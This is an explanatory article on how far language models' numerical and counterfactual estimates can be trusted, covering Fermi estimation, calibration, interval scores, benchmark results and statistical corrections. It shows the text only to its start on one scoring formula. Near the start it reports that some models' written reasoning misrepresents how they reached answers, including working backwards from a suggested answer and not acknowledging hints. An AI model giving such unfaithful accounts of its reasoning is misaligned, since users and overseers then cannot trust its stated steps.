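# Can language models produce trustworthy counterfactual and quantitative estimates?

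## What an estimate is and how it can be checked

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them mostly to write, program and find things out, but they also ask for numbers that nobody has measured, such as how long a piece of work would have taken by hand, how likely a war is before the summer, or how many years later an invention would have arrived if its inventor had died young. The model usually gives a figure, often with a calculation and a range. People have used some of these figures as evidence in policy papers and public argument.

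How far such a figure deserves trust depends partly on how it came about and partly on what anyone can compare it with.

### How a model comes to state a number

A model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some models, single digits. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the model generates probabilities for the next token, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. A number such as 4,700 may therefore take several draws, and asking the same question twice can produce two different numbers. The size of the number may still be largely settled before the first digit appears. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained small auxiliary networks to read the internal state of Llama-2-7B just before it continued a series of numbers. From that state alone,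 the networks could identify the next number's power of ten more than 90% of the time. They could also predict how widely the model's answers would vary over repeated draws. Llama-2-7B is a small and old model, and continuing a series is a narrower task than estimating an unknown quantity.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. That text does not always show how the model reached its number. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another found its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. In another case, the researchers asked for a cosine that the model could not compute and told it what answer a person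 had reached by hand. The model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate step that would lead to it. These are selected cases, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) provides broader evidence from twelve reasoning models, which were given multiple-choice questions with hints added. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

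Other experiments show that the written steps can help produce the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read two large models' final answers to easy recall questions from the models' internal activity long before the text revealed them. On graduate-level science questions, the internal answer and the text developed much more closely together. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two small models working on arithmetic word problems almost never had the right answer after the first step and built it up gradually. An estimate of an unmeasured quantity mixes recall with arithmetic, so the model may settle on the number before writing the steps or reach it through them, and the text does not show which. A reader can check the arithmetic and dispute the inputs without assuming that the calculation came before the number.

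### Fermi estimates

The calculation in such an answer is usually a Fermi estimate, which splits the unknown quantity into factors that one can guess separately. The forum LessWrong defines a Fermi estimate as a rough calculation that aims to be right within about an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who judged the strength of the first atomic bomb test by dropping scraps of paper and seeing how far the blast carried them. He estimated 10 kilotons of TNT, and the accepted value is now 21.

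The standard classroom example is the number of piano tuners in a city. Take a city of three million people:

- 2 people per household makes 1,500,000 households.
- 1 household in 20 with a piano makes 75,000 pianos.
- 1 tuning per piano per year makes 75,000 tunings.
- 4 tunings a day on 250 working days makes 1,000 tunings per tuner per year.
- 75,000 divided by 1,000 makes 75 tuners.

The population is known from records. The other five inputs are guesses: household size, piano ownership, tunings per piano, tunings per day and working days. Suppose each guess is uncertain by a factor of 2, so the true value might well be half or double the guess.

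Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the errors add on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, some raise the result and others lower it, and the typical size of the total error grows only with the square root of the number of factors. Five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, then give a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. This puts the number of tuners in the city somewhere between 16 and 350. If "a factor of 2" means one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, about 86% of estimates built this way land within a factor of ten of the truth, which is the only accuracy expected of a Fermi estimate.

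If all five errors point the same way, they don't cancel, so the combined factor is 2 to the power 5, or 32, and the range runs from 2 tuners to 2,400. Real cases tend to fall between this and full independence. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the factor is about 15. For example, someone who grew up among musicians may overestimate both how many people own pianos and how often they have them tuned. A language model takes all five inputs from the same training, so anyone who treats their errors as independent has to justify that assumption. Asking the model fifty times and averaging the answers does not make the errors independent, because averaging removes the scatter between answers but not the error they share.

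The same arithmetic shows how a person or program with a result already in mind can steer a decomposition towards it. Changing each guess by no more than a factor of 2 can produce any figure from 2 tuners to 2,400, and no single step will look unreasonable. Claude did this on a small scale when it worked backwards in the cosine example. A list of plausible factors is therefore good evidence that a number is possible, but much weaker evidence that it is right.

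### Calibration, coverage and the interval score

A careful estimate comes with a range. A 90% interval is a range with an estimated 90% chance of containing the true value. An estimator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its estimates are right, so that nine in ten of its 90% intervals contain the true value and seven in ten of the events it rates at 70% occur. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals.

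Coverage is the share of intervals in a batch that contain the true value. A single miss doesn't show that an estimator is poorly calibrated, since 90% intervals should miss one time in ten. Small batches give only a rough measure of coverage. A perfectly calibrated estimator's coverage will typically differ from 90% by about 7 percentage points over 20 questions, and by just over 1 point over 500. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used a test set of 500 Fermi questions and found that the models' intervals were much too narrow.

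Good coverage is also easy to fake. An estimator could answer nine questions with "between zero and a trillion trillion" and the tenth with a range that is certain to miss, and so achieve exactly 90% coverage while conveying nothing. The interval score closes this loophole by charging for width as well as for misses:

**score = width + (2/α) × distance missed**

Here α is the intended miss rate, 0.10 for a 90% interval. The distance is zero when the truth lies inside the interval. Otherwise, it is measured from the truth to the nearer end of the interval. Lower scores are better.

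Epstein and colleagues apply the score to exponents, so 9 stands for 10⁹, or a billion. Suppose the true value is 9. The interval [5, 7], from a hundred thousand to ten million, has a width of 2 and misses the true value by 2, so it scores 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. The interval [3, 10], from a thousand to ten billion, has a width of 7 and contains the true value, so it scores 7. Most readers would have thought the first answer was better informed. The interval [8, 10] would have beaten both with a score of 2.

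The multiplier 2/α makes honest reporting the best strategy. Moving the upper end of a 90% interval outwards by a small step adds that step to the penalty for width, but takes twenty times the step off the penalty for missing whenever the truth lies further out still. The move therefore lowers the expected penalty only as long as the estimator sees more than a 1 in 20 chance of the truth lying beyond that end. The same holds at the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 5% on each side, as a 90% interval should. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that such rules encourage forecasters to make careful assessments and to be honest.

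Published scores at different confidence levels can't be compared, because the multiplier rises from 20 to 200 at 99% confidence. A few very large misses can also dominate an average score, since the penalty grows with distance.

### Right order, wrong size

Many tests report how well estimates correlate with the true values, but correlation doesn't measure how close they are. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, illustrate this with the calipers that doctors use to measure fat under the skin. The calipers pinch a fold of skin, so they measure two thicknesses of fat. A plot of the full reading against half the reading is a straight line with a correlation of 1.0, although one number is always twice the other. Similarly, a model whose estimates are all twice the true value correlates perfectly with the truth.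 It has perfect rank accuracy, because it puts quantities in the right order of size, but poor level accuracy, because it gets their sizes wrong.

Two sets of measurements can correlate strongly and still differ too much to be useful. Bland and Altman compared two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out, using 17 people. The readings correlated at 0.94, but Bland and Altman calculated that one meter could read about 80 litres a minute below the other or 76 above it, on readings that mostly lay between 400 and 650. They judged that unacceptable for clinical use. They also noted that correlation rises with the range of the things measured, and that it was weaker among people with low readings, and among people with high ones, than in the whole group. Range matters for Fermi questions because the answers in the set that Epstein and colleagues used can lie anywhere between 10⁻¹⁰⁰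 and 10¹⁰⁰. Over that range, estimates could be off by a factor of a thousand every time and still correlate almost perfectly with the correct answers.

The kind of accuracy needed depends on the decision. To choose the more promising of two programmes, it is enough that the estimates rank them correctly, but setting a budget also requires the size of the effect to be right. If all the estimates were off by the same factor, this would do little harm as long as the factor were known, because one could divide by it. Finding the factor requires a validation sample, which is a set of cases with measured answers.

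### What would have happened otherwise

The number of piano tuners is hard to guess, but somebody could count them. A counterfactual estimate is much harder to check because it concerns what would have happened had some fact been different, which nobody can observe.

Statisticians describe the problem using potential outcomes. For a patient and a drug, these are Y(1), the patient's health with the drug, and Y(0), the same patient's health at the same time without it. The effect of the drug on that patient is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). The patient either takes the drug or does not, so one of the two outcomes never happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) adds that the limit is logical as well as statistical, so more data of the same sort will not fill in the missing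 outcome.

Comparing patients who took the drug with patients who did not can be badly misleading. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) cites a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery had the higher success rate both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). The less invasive procedure did better overall because doctors had given it mainly to patients with small stones, whose condition was less serious. Comparing patients with similar-sized stones corrects this error, but the groups may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

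A randomised trial also accounts for unrecorded differences. If chance alone decides who gets which treatment, the two groups differ on average only in the treatment, and the difference between their average results estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). The trial does not measure the effect on each individual. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, treats individual effects as unmeasurable except in identical twins, one treated and one not, provided that nothing else about them could affect the outcome.

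Knowing a treatment's average effect can still leave it uncertain whether the treatment helped a particular patient. Suppose that in a flawless trial two thirds of the treated patients recover and one third of the untreated, and that Ann took the medicine and recovered. Perhaps a third of patients recover either way, a third recover only with the medicine, and a third do not recover at all. Then half of those who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway, and the chance that it helped Ann is 1 in 2. Or perhaps two thirds of patients recover only with the medicine and the remaining third only without it. Then it certainly helped her. Both possibilities predict the same trial results, so a trial of any size would leave the chance anywhere between a half and one. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) examines whether evidence about the steps between treatment and recovery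 can narrow such bounds, and finds that even under ideal conditions the gain can be modest. Further assumptions about what causes what do narrow them, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows, but those assumptions have to be defended.

Researchers can run a trial on patients like Ann, but they cannot run one on a historical event. If someone asks how much later the telephone would have come without Alexander Graham Bell, there is no group of comparable worlds from which to remove Bell at random, and no twin of our world to compare it with. One can still reason about the case from rival inventors and the state of the technology, and some answers will be much better argued than others. Judges can grade how well a model argues for its answer, but they cannot check the answer against the date when the telephone would have arrived without Bell.

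### Three kinds of target

The numbers that people ask models for therefore fall into three kinds, according to what could show them wrong.

**Some estimates are of quantities that someone can look up or that time will reveal**, such as populations, prices, next year's unemployment rate and whether a war begins by a given date. The error can be measured by comparing the estimate with a reference value, but the reference value is sometimes wrong. Epstein and colleagues print a sample question that asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and they give 10¹³ as the correct answer. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.85 square centimetres, so the answer should be roughly 4 × 10¹⁴, some forty times as many. A model may also have met the recorded answer during training, in which case it is recalling the answer and not estimating it. Future values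 avoid that problem, but a probability forecast can't be checked against a single outcome. A 30% chance of war is compatible with both war and peace, so only a run of such forecasts can show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

Some estimates are of **average effects that an experiment can measure**, such as how much a reminder letter raises election turnout or how much faster programmers finish a set of tasks with an AI tool. The experimental result is itself an estimate with a margin of error, so some of the gap between it and the model's estimate may come from error in the experiment. A model may correctly predict which of several treatments works best but misjudge by how much, so its ranking and its effect sizes need separate scores.

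Nobody ever observes the outcome of a **single-case counterfactual**, so outsiders can't check the figure itself. They can check the facts the answer relies on, its arithmetic, and whether it stays about the same when the question is reworded.

Slightly rewording a question can change what kind of question it is. "How much time does AI save on reports like this one?" is about an average, which a firm could measure by assigning the tool at random to some of its staff. If someone has already written a report with AI, "How long would this report have taken without AI?" is a single-case counterfactual, even if the report is an ordinary one.

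## Fermi questions with known answers

Anyone can check a Fermi estimate against an answer already worked out by a better method. Quiz writers and school competitions have produced well over a thousand such questions with known answers, and researchers have used them to test language models since 2021. The questions are often silly, but answering them takes the same skills as making many serious estimates.

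### REALFP, 2021 to 2026

Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, took 928 questions from websites, quizzes and Fermi competitions, called the collection REALFP and kept 558 of them for testing. One asks how many jelly beans fill a bucket, another how far the sea would rise if all the ice in the world melted. The scoring rule follows the Science Olympiad, a school competition in the United States. Contestants there earn full points for the right power of ten and lose a third of the points for each power of ten they are out. REALFP uses a continuous version:

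**score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate / reference answer)| / 3)**

An exact answer scores 1, an answer off by a factor of 10 scores 0.67, and an answer off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

The language models of 2021 did badly. Kalyan and colleagues trained T5, a Google model, on some of the questions, and it scored 0.21 on the test set, slightly less than the 0.22 for answering 1,000 to every question. A small network that predicted a number directly from the wording did best, at 0.32, but its answers were still typically off by a factor of about 100. T5 got some good answers by accident. To estimate the number of people in the air over Europe at any moment, it multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe" and got 100,000. This scored 0.98 because the reference answer is 85,090.

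Later models have done much better. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues tested three of them with prompts of varying detail in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025). In May 2026, Sentinel, which is building its own Fermi benchmark, gave a frontier model 557 of the test questions and published the results as *REALFP* (2026).

| Estimator | Mean score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on REALFP questions | 0.21 | Kalyan and colleagues |
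| The number 1,000 every time | 0.22 | Kalyan and colleagues |
| Small regression network | 0.32 | Kalyan and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40–0.42 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.44–0.47 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47–0.50 | Liu and colleagues |
| Unnamed frontier model, May 2026 | 0.61 | Sentinel |

The frontier model's mean score was 0.606 and its median was 0.737. A score of 0.737 corresponds to an error of about a factor of 6, so half the answers were at least that close. The mean is lower because a minority of answers scored very badly. Sentinel does not name the model, which makes the run hard to repeat. The questions and answers have been on the internet since 2021, so some may have been in the model's training data.

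The number of steps in the reference solution barely affected the score, which was 0.608 for solutions of one or two steps and 0.602 for those of five or more. The size of the answer mattered more. The model averaged 0.67 when the answer was between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 when it was over a billion, and 0.39 when it was below 1.

Sentinel (2026) has also written 29 questions with reference answers based on cited sources, and one of them shows how an estimate can be off by a factor of 6. The question is what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The reference calculation divides 4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes of cement a year by 300 to 400 kilograms of cement per cubic metre of concrete, then divides the resulting volume by the canyon's 4.17 trillion cubic metres, which gives about 0.28%.

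The model under test used 4 to 5 billion tonnes for world concrete production. That is roughly the figure for cement, which makes up only about a seventh of concrete by weight. The model used a reasonable density for concrete and a canyon volume close to the official one, but its answer was about 0.05%, a sixth of the true value. On REALFP's scale that would score 0.74, almost exactly the median of the rerun. The model's 90% interval extended less than a factor of 2 either side of its central estimate, so the true value was far outside it. The interval accounted for error in the size of each input, but not for the possibility that one input was for the wrong material.

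### When the answer key is wrong

Some low scores come from errors in the reference answers. Kalyan and colleagues warned that their supporting facts, which came from the annotators' experience and the internet, were not always accurate. One question asks how many cigarettes people have smoked throughout history. The reference solution multiplies one recent year's sales, 6.9 trillion, by the 157 years since cigarettes first went on sale, which assumes that annual sales never changed. If sales had instead risen in a straight line from zero, the true total would be half the reference answer, and a model that gave the true total would score 0.90. The reference answer for the number of people flying over Europe is similarly flawed, because it assigns Europe 6.7% of the world's air passengers based on its approximate share of the world's land.

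Liu and colleagues dropped two questions because their reference answers were inaccurate, and Sentinel found a physics question whose reference answer was calculated with the wrong formula. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports the most systematic check. On 29 of 529 questions, 15 models broadly agreed with each other but differed from the answer key by a factor of 30 or more. Fortuna and Bertalanič could independently check the values for four of the 29, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed.

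These errors keep even a perfect estimator from getting a perfect score. If the key is wrong by at least a factor of 30 on 29 of 529 questions, a perfect estimator loses between half a point and a full point on each of the 29, and averages between 0.945 and 0.973. That accounts for at most about a seventh of the gap between Sentinel's 0.606 and a perfect score. The audit misses smaller errors in the key, and any errors on questions where the models disagree with each other. But even if every reference answer were off by a factor of 2, a perfect estimator would score 0.90. Errors in the key therefore can't explain most of the shortfall, though they would make it hard to tell two very good models apart. A model that repeats an error in the key also gets full marks for it.

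### FermiEval

REALFP scores only a single-number estimate. FermiEval, which Epstein and colleagues published in October 2025, tests the range around the estimate. They used 1,000 Science Olympiad questions, half for fitting corrections and half for testing, and expressed each answer as a power of ten. One question is how many feet of wrapping are needed to label enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool. The pool holds about two million cans, each needing about a foot of wrapping, so the answer is 6, for 10⁶.

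Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which they call Grok-3-mini in the text and Grok-4-fast in the results. These models were cheap even in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Each model had to end its reply with two whole numbers, L and U, meaning that the answer lay between 10ᴸ and 10ᵁ with the stated confidence. The prompt allowed brief reasoning but limited the reply to 256 tokens. Three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, were also overconfident.

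Across the main models, 99% confidence intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 64%, so it missed on about 180 of the 500 questions, where a calibrated estimator would have missed on about 5. Its average interval score at 99% confidence was 238, and each power of ten by which an interval misses adds 200 to the score for that question. Unless the intervals were enormously wide, the misses must have averaged about three powers of ten, though a few extreme cases may account for much of that.

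Asking for a higher confidence level barely increased coverage. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's coverage with two hypothetical patterns. The third column shows the coverage that would be expected if the model's intervals were always too narrow by the same factor and its errors followed a bell curve. The last column is based on the hypothesis that Epstein and colleagues proposed to explain the results.

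| Confidence requested | GPT-4o-mini's coverage | If always too narrow by the same factor | Perception tunnel with β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 63% | 58.5% |
| 95% | 59% | 71% | 61.8% |
| 99% | 64% | 84% | 64.4% |

If GPT-4o-mini had been only overconfident, and had interpreted 99% correctly, it would have widened its intervals enough to raise coverage from 63% to about 84%. Instead, its coverage stayed about the same. With 500 questions, each coverage figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the dip at 95% may be noise. The requirement to use whole powers of ten may also have discouraged small adjustments, since the smallest possible change to either end of an interval was a factor of ten.

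*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that three newer models, from late 2025, gave wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, though not wide enough. The best of the eleven models tested gave 90% intervals that contained the true answer 79% of the time.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has, in effect, a full probability distribution over possible answers to a question, but each time uses only an interval containing a share β of the total probability. The interval's position varies randomly between queries, and the model answers as if the interval were the whole distribution.

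Suppose β is 0.65. A 90% interval taken from the slice cuts off 5% of the slice at each end and so contains 0.90 × 0.65, or 58.5%, of the full spread. A 99% interval contains 0.99 × 0.65, or 64.4%. Coverage never rises above 65% at any confidence level, because every interval lies within the slice.

This reproduces the plateau, but so would the simpler explanation that the model gives much the same interval whatever percentage appears in the prompt. A second experiment, on GPT-4o-mini, provides better support. Epstein and colleagues asked for a single whole number and built intervals from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible first token. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three confidence levels, which suggests that the model's internal probabilities reflected much more uncertainty than its stated intervals did. At 90% confidence, however, the new intervals had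 a worse interval score than the stated ones.

The hypothesis also predicts that, if the slice moves at random, repeated queries should produce different intervals whose ends together trace out the full spread. One would ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers a correct 90% interval whatever the size of β, provided that the full spread was right to begin with, but they don't test it in an experiment.

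An overconfident model that gave the same narrow interval every time would contradict the hypothesis, because an interval that never changes must cover the whole spread rather than a slice of it. There is some reason to expect such models. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for single estimates with sampling randomness set fairly low. For five of the 15 models, at least three out of five answers were identical or nearly identical on half the questions. But they didn't ask for intervals, and the answers varied more when the randomness was set higher.

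### Correcting the intervals afterwards

It is easier to correct a model's overconfidence than to explain it. If the model's intervals are too narrow on questions with known answers, one can measure the shortfall and widen its later intervals accordingly. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that do this without requiring an explanation of why the intervals are too narrow.

Suppose a model gives 90% intervals, in powers of ten, for 19 calibration questions. On 12 of them the interval contains the true value. On five it misses by 1, on one by 3 and on one by 6. The correction takes these steps:

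1. Sort the 19 misses from smallest to largest, counting the intervals that contain the truth as zero or less.
2. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.90, which gives 18, and take the 18th miss in the list. Here it is 3.
3. Widen every new interval by 3 at both ends.

An interval of [5, 7] becomes [2, 10], which runs from a hundred to ten billion. The 18th miss is chosen because a new question of the same kind adds a twentieth miss, which is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 places in the list. The new miss therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th, in which case the widened interval contains the truth.

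Higher confidence levels need more calibration questions. A 99% interval needs at least 99, and even with 500, the fifth-largest miss alone determines how much to widen the interval.

When Epstein and colleagues applied the method to FermiEval, coverage was close to the requested level for all three main models. The average interval score fell by 25% at 90% confidence and by 59% (54% in their abstract) at 99%. The improvement comes entirely from more accurate statements of uncertainty, since the method adds nothing to the model's knowledge. The version that Epstein and colleagues used widens every interval by the same amount, including those for questions the model could have answered exactly. The method guarantees coverage only on average over many questions, not for any particular one.

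The correction also works on more recent models. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), the models' 95% intervals initially contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. A version of the correction that widens each interval in proportion to its stated width brought most of these rates close to 95%.

This depends on the new question being of the same kind as the calibration questions. The technical condition is exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains informally as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. If someone shuffled the 19 calibration questions together with the new one, you should not be able to tell from the sizes of the misses which was new. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) describes this condition as hard to verify and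 often violated in practice. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives drift over time and correlation between neighbouring data points as examples of violations.

Epstein and colleagues split one pool of competition questions into two halves, so the condition held almost by design. Policy questions may well not meet it. Quiz writers pick questions with known answers, whereas an official usually asks how many hours a new tool would save because nobody has measured it. If little has been written about the subject, the model's errors could be larger than on the quiz, and the widened intervals would still be too narrow.

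The errors could also be much smaller. Widening an estimate of 2 to 4 million hours by a factor of 1,000 in each direction, based on questions about soup cans and ants, would give a range of 2,000 to 4 billion hours. That range would very probably contain the true value, but it would be too wide to help anyone set a budget.

Statisticians can sometimes adjust for the difference by giving more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that this works if the difference is known or can be estimated from a large set of new questions, which don't need answers. But weighting can't help if no calibration question resembles the new one, and someone with a single policy question has no large set to estimate the difference from. It is more direct to calibrate on policy quantities that somebody has measured, if enough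 of them exist.

### Asking again and asking other models

Another common remedy is to ask one model for the estimate many times, or to ask several models, and take the average. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the standard error of the average falls with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of 30 guesses is about five and a half times as accurate as a single guess. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested how much of this improvement holds for language models.

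They put the 529 REALFP questions with usable numerical answers to 15 open-weight models, whose makers let anyone download and run them. The models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most of them answered each question about 350 times, and the total came to 2.51 million answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

**error = overall bias + question error + scatter**

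The overall bias is the model's average error across all questions. The question error is the further amount by which the model is wrong, on average, about one particular question. The scatter is what still differs from one answer to the next. If A is the variance of the question errors and B the average variance of the scatter, then the average of N answers has an expected squared error of

**bias² + A + B/N**

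Only the last term shrinks as N grows. The whole case for asking again therefore rests on how large B is compared with A.

B was small. In the median model, question error made up 0.906 of the variance and scatter the rest. By the standard formula N / (1 + (N − 1) × 0.906), 30 answers carry as much information as 1.10 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7% and by no more than 5.4% in any model. If the errors on each question had been as likely to fall above the truth as below it, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Averaging can help this little when, as in the concrete example, a model has learned the figure for cement as the figure for concrete and is likely to use it in most of its 30 answers.

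The result held on the same 500 test questions that FermiEval uses, where averaging 30 answers cut the error by a median of 1.0%.

This result seems to conflict with an earlier experiment. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked models how many marbles, sweets or coins would fit in various containers, and took the median of 30 answers. For Llama 2 70B, using the median instead of the model's single most likely answer reduced the average error from 29 times the true value to 0.49 times. For GPT-4 the error fell only from 1.04 to 1.00, and answering zero to every question would also have scored 1.00. The formula accounts for both results. The older, weaker models' answers varied widely, so taking the median removed much of their error, while GPT-4 had much less scatter to remove. When Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated these questions, they too found more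 scatter than on REALFP, and the error of one model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 22%. The set has only 15 questions, which is too few for firm conclusions.

Using different models helped only a little, even though one model need not have learned another's mistakes. Errors in single answers to the same question from two different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than models from different families.

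All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically at about 2 million. A model with the median degree of this bias would estimate a true value of 2 billion as around 150 million. Averaging the estimates of several models does not remove the bias, because they all share it.

Stretching the estimates back out does not work either. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted the straight line that best predicted the true exponent from the estimated one. The fit moved the estimates further towards the middle, because an extreme estimate was more often a mistake than a sign of an extreme true value. This correction reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 2.7%, mostly by removing the overall bias. Compression accounted for only about a sixth of the question error, and the models' errors were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers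 removed it. The data do not show why the errors are correlated. The models may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, or the wording of some questions may mislead them all. Faults in the answer key would produce the same pattern, but removing the 29 suspect questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

Combining five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than averaging repeated answers from each model separately. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, combining them would have cut the standard error by 55%. Fortuna and Bertalanič also scored all 4,928 combinations of two to five of the models, with some models counted more than once, using the geometric mean of the answers. None reliably beat gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate single model. However, identifying the most accurate model requires questions with known answers.

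Letting the models discuss their answers brought their estimates closer together but barely made them more accurate. Five copies of a model saw each other's estimates and revised their own over three rounds. The typical spread between their estimates fell by 93%, while the question error fell by 0.9%. Accuracy improved just as much when copies revised their answers without seeing the others' estimates.

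In a further experiment, the researchers had a mixed group of five models list their factors, then used a calculator to multiply them. This made the estimates worse, raising the share that were off by more than a factor of 100 from 52% to 67%. Arithmetic was evidently not the main problem. When several factors are badly wrong, their correctly calculated product can be further from the truth than a rough guess at the final answer.

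Eleven of the 15 models behind these figures were small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the extended reasoning that newer models use before they answer. The prompts also told the models to state the answer before the reasoning, so the written steps had little chance to improve the number. On REALFP, between 30% and 63% of single answers were off by more than a factor of 100, depending on the model. Sentinel's frontier model was clearly more accurate, with half its answers within a factor of 6. Nobody has yet published the same split between question error and scatter for a frontier model.

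The figure of 0.906 may not apply to a more accurate model, which could have less question error, less scatter or less of both. The formula would still apply, and anyone can measure the scatter by asking the same question 30 times, but measuring the question error requires known answers. A published figure for concrete would have reduced the question error in the Grand Canyon estimate, but Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test whether looking up a value for each factor would reduce it in general.

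## Statistics and future values the models could not have memorised

Some of the models' success on Fermi questions may be recall, since many of the answers were already on the internet. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of how well a model would estimate a quantity that nobody has measured. Researchers mainly avoid this problem by asking models to estimate either statistics so obscure that nobody is likely to have published them, which the researchers calculate themselves, or values that do not exist yet.

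### Statistics computed for the test

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 178 statistics calculated from three datasets: 74 from NHANES, the US government's health and nutrition survey; 61 from PitchBook, a commercial database of company financing; and 43 from job adverts on Glassdoor. Nineteen of the statistics are averages over a whole dataset, such as the mean weight of American adults. Each of the other 159 is an average over a group that a program defined by combining up to three conditions at random, such as adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The program kept a group only if its average differed from the overall average by at least 5%, so a model could not do well by simply quoting the overall average. Some of the raw data is public and may have been in the models' training text, but a model would have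 to filter and average the records from memory to reproduce one of these averages.

For each average, the models had to give a full probability distribution by choosing a type of curve (normal, lognormal or beta) and its parameters. They were told that the spread should reflect uncertainty about the group's average, not variation among its members. The prompt included a long warning about units. The parameters of a lognormal curve are logarithms, so a model that enters 30 for an estimate of 30 dollars has predicted about ten trillion dollars. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, made so many unit mistakes that Renda and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis.

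Errors in kilograms and dollars can't be averaged together, so Renda and colleagues compared each model with a simple baseline, the average of five cases drawn at random from the relevant group. This baseline is weak. If the weights in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people will typically be off by about 7 kg. Even so, most models' average errors were no smaller than the baseline's, and some were much larger.

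The table shows how often o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, came closer to the truth than the average of a random sample.

| Cases in the sample | Job adverts | Company financing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

o4-mini's health estimates were about as accurate as estimates from a sample of 10 to 20 people, but its job advert estimates were less accurate than those from a sample of five adverts. The second comparison may be a little unfair to the model, because the sample came from the same adverts that determined the right answer and so shared their oddities, while the model had only general knowledge of jobs. The financing column barely changes, probably because of the data more than the model. Funding is so unequal that even an average of 30 companies depends heavily on whether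 the sample includes an exceptionally well-funded one.

The model's estimate was more useful as a starting point. When Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution with the sampled cases, the result beat the sample alone about 70% of the time on job adverts and 70% to 82% on financing. On health, it beat the sample alone 70% of the time with five people but had no advantage with 30.

To judge the whole distribution and not only its centre, they used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

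**CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx**

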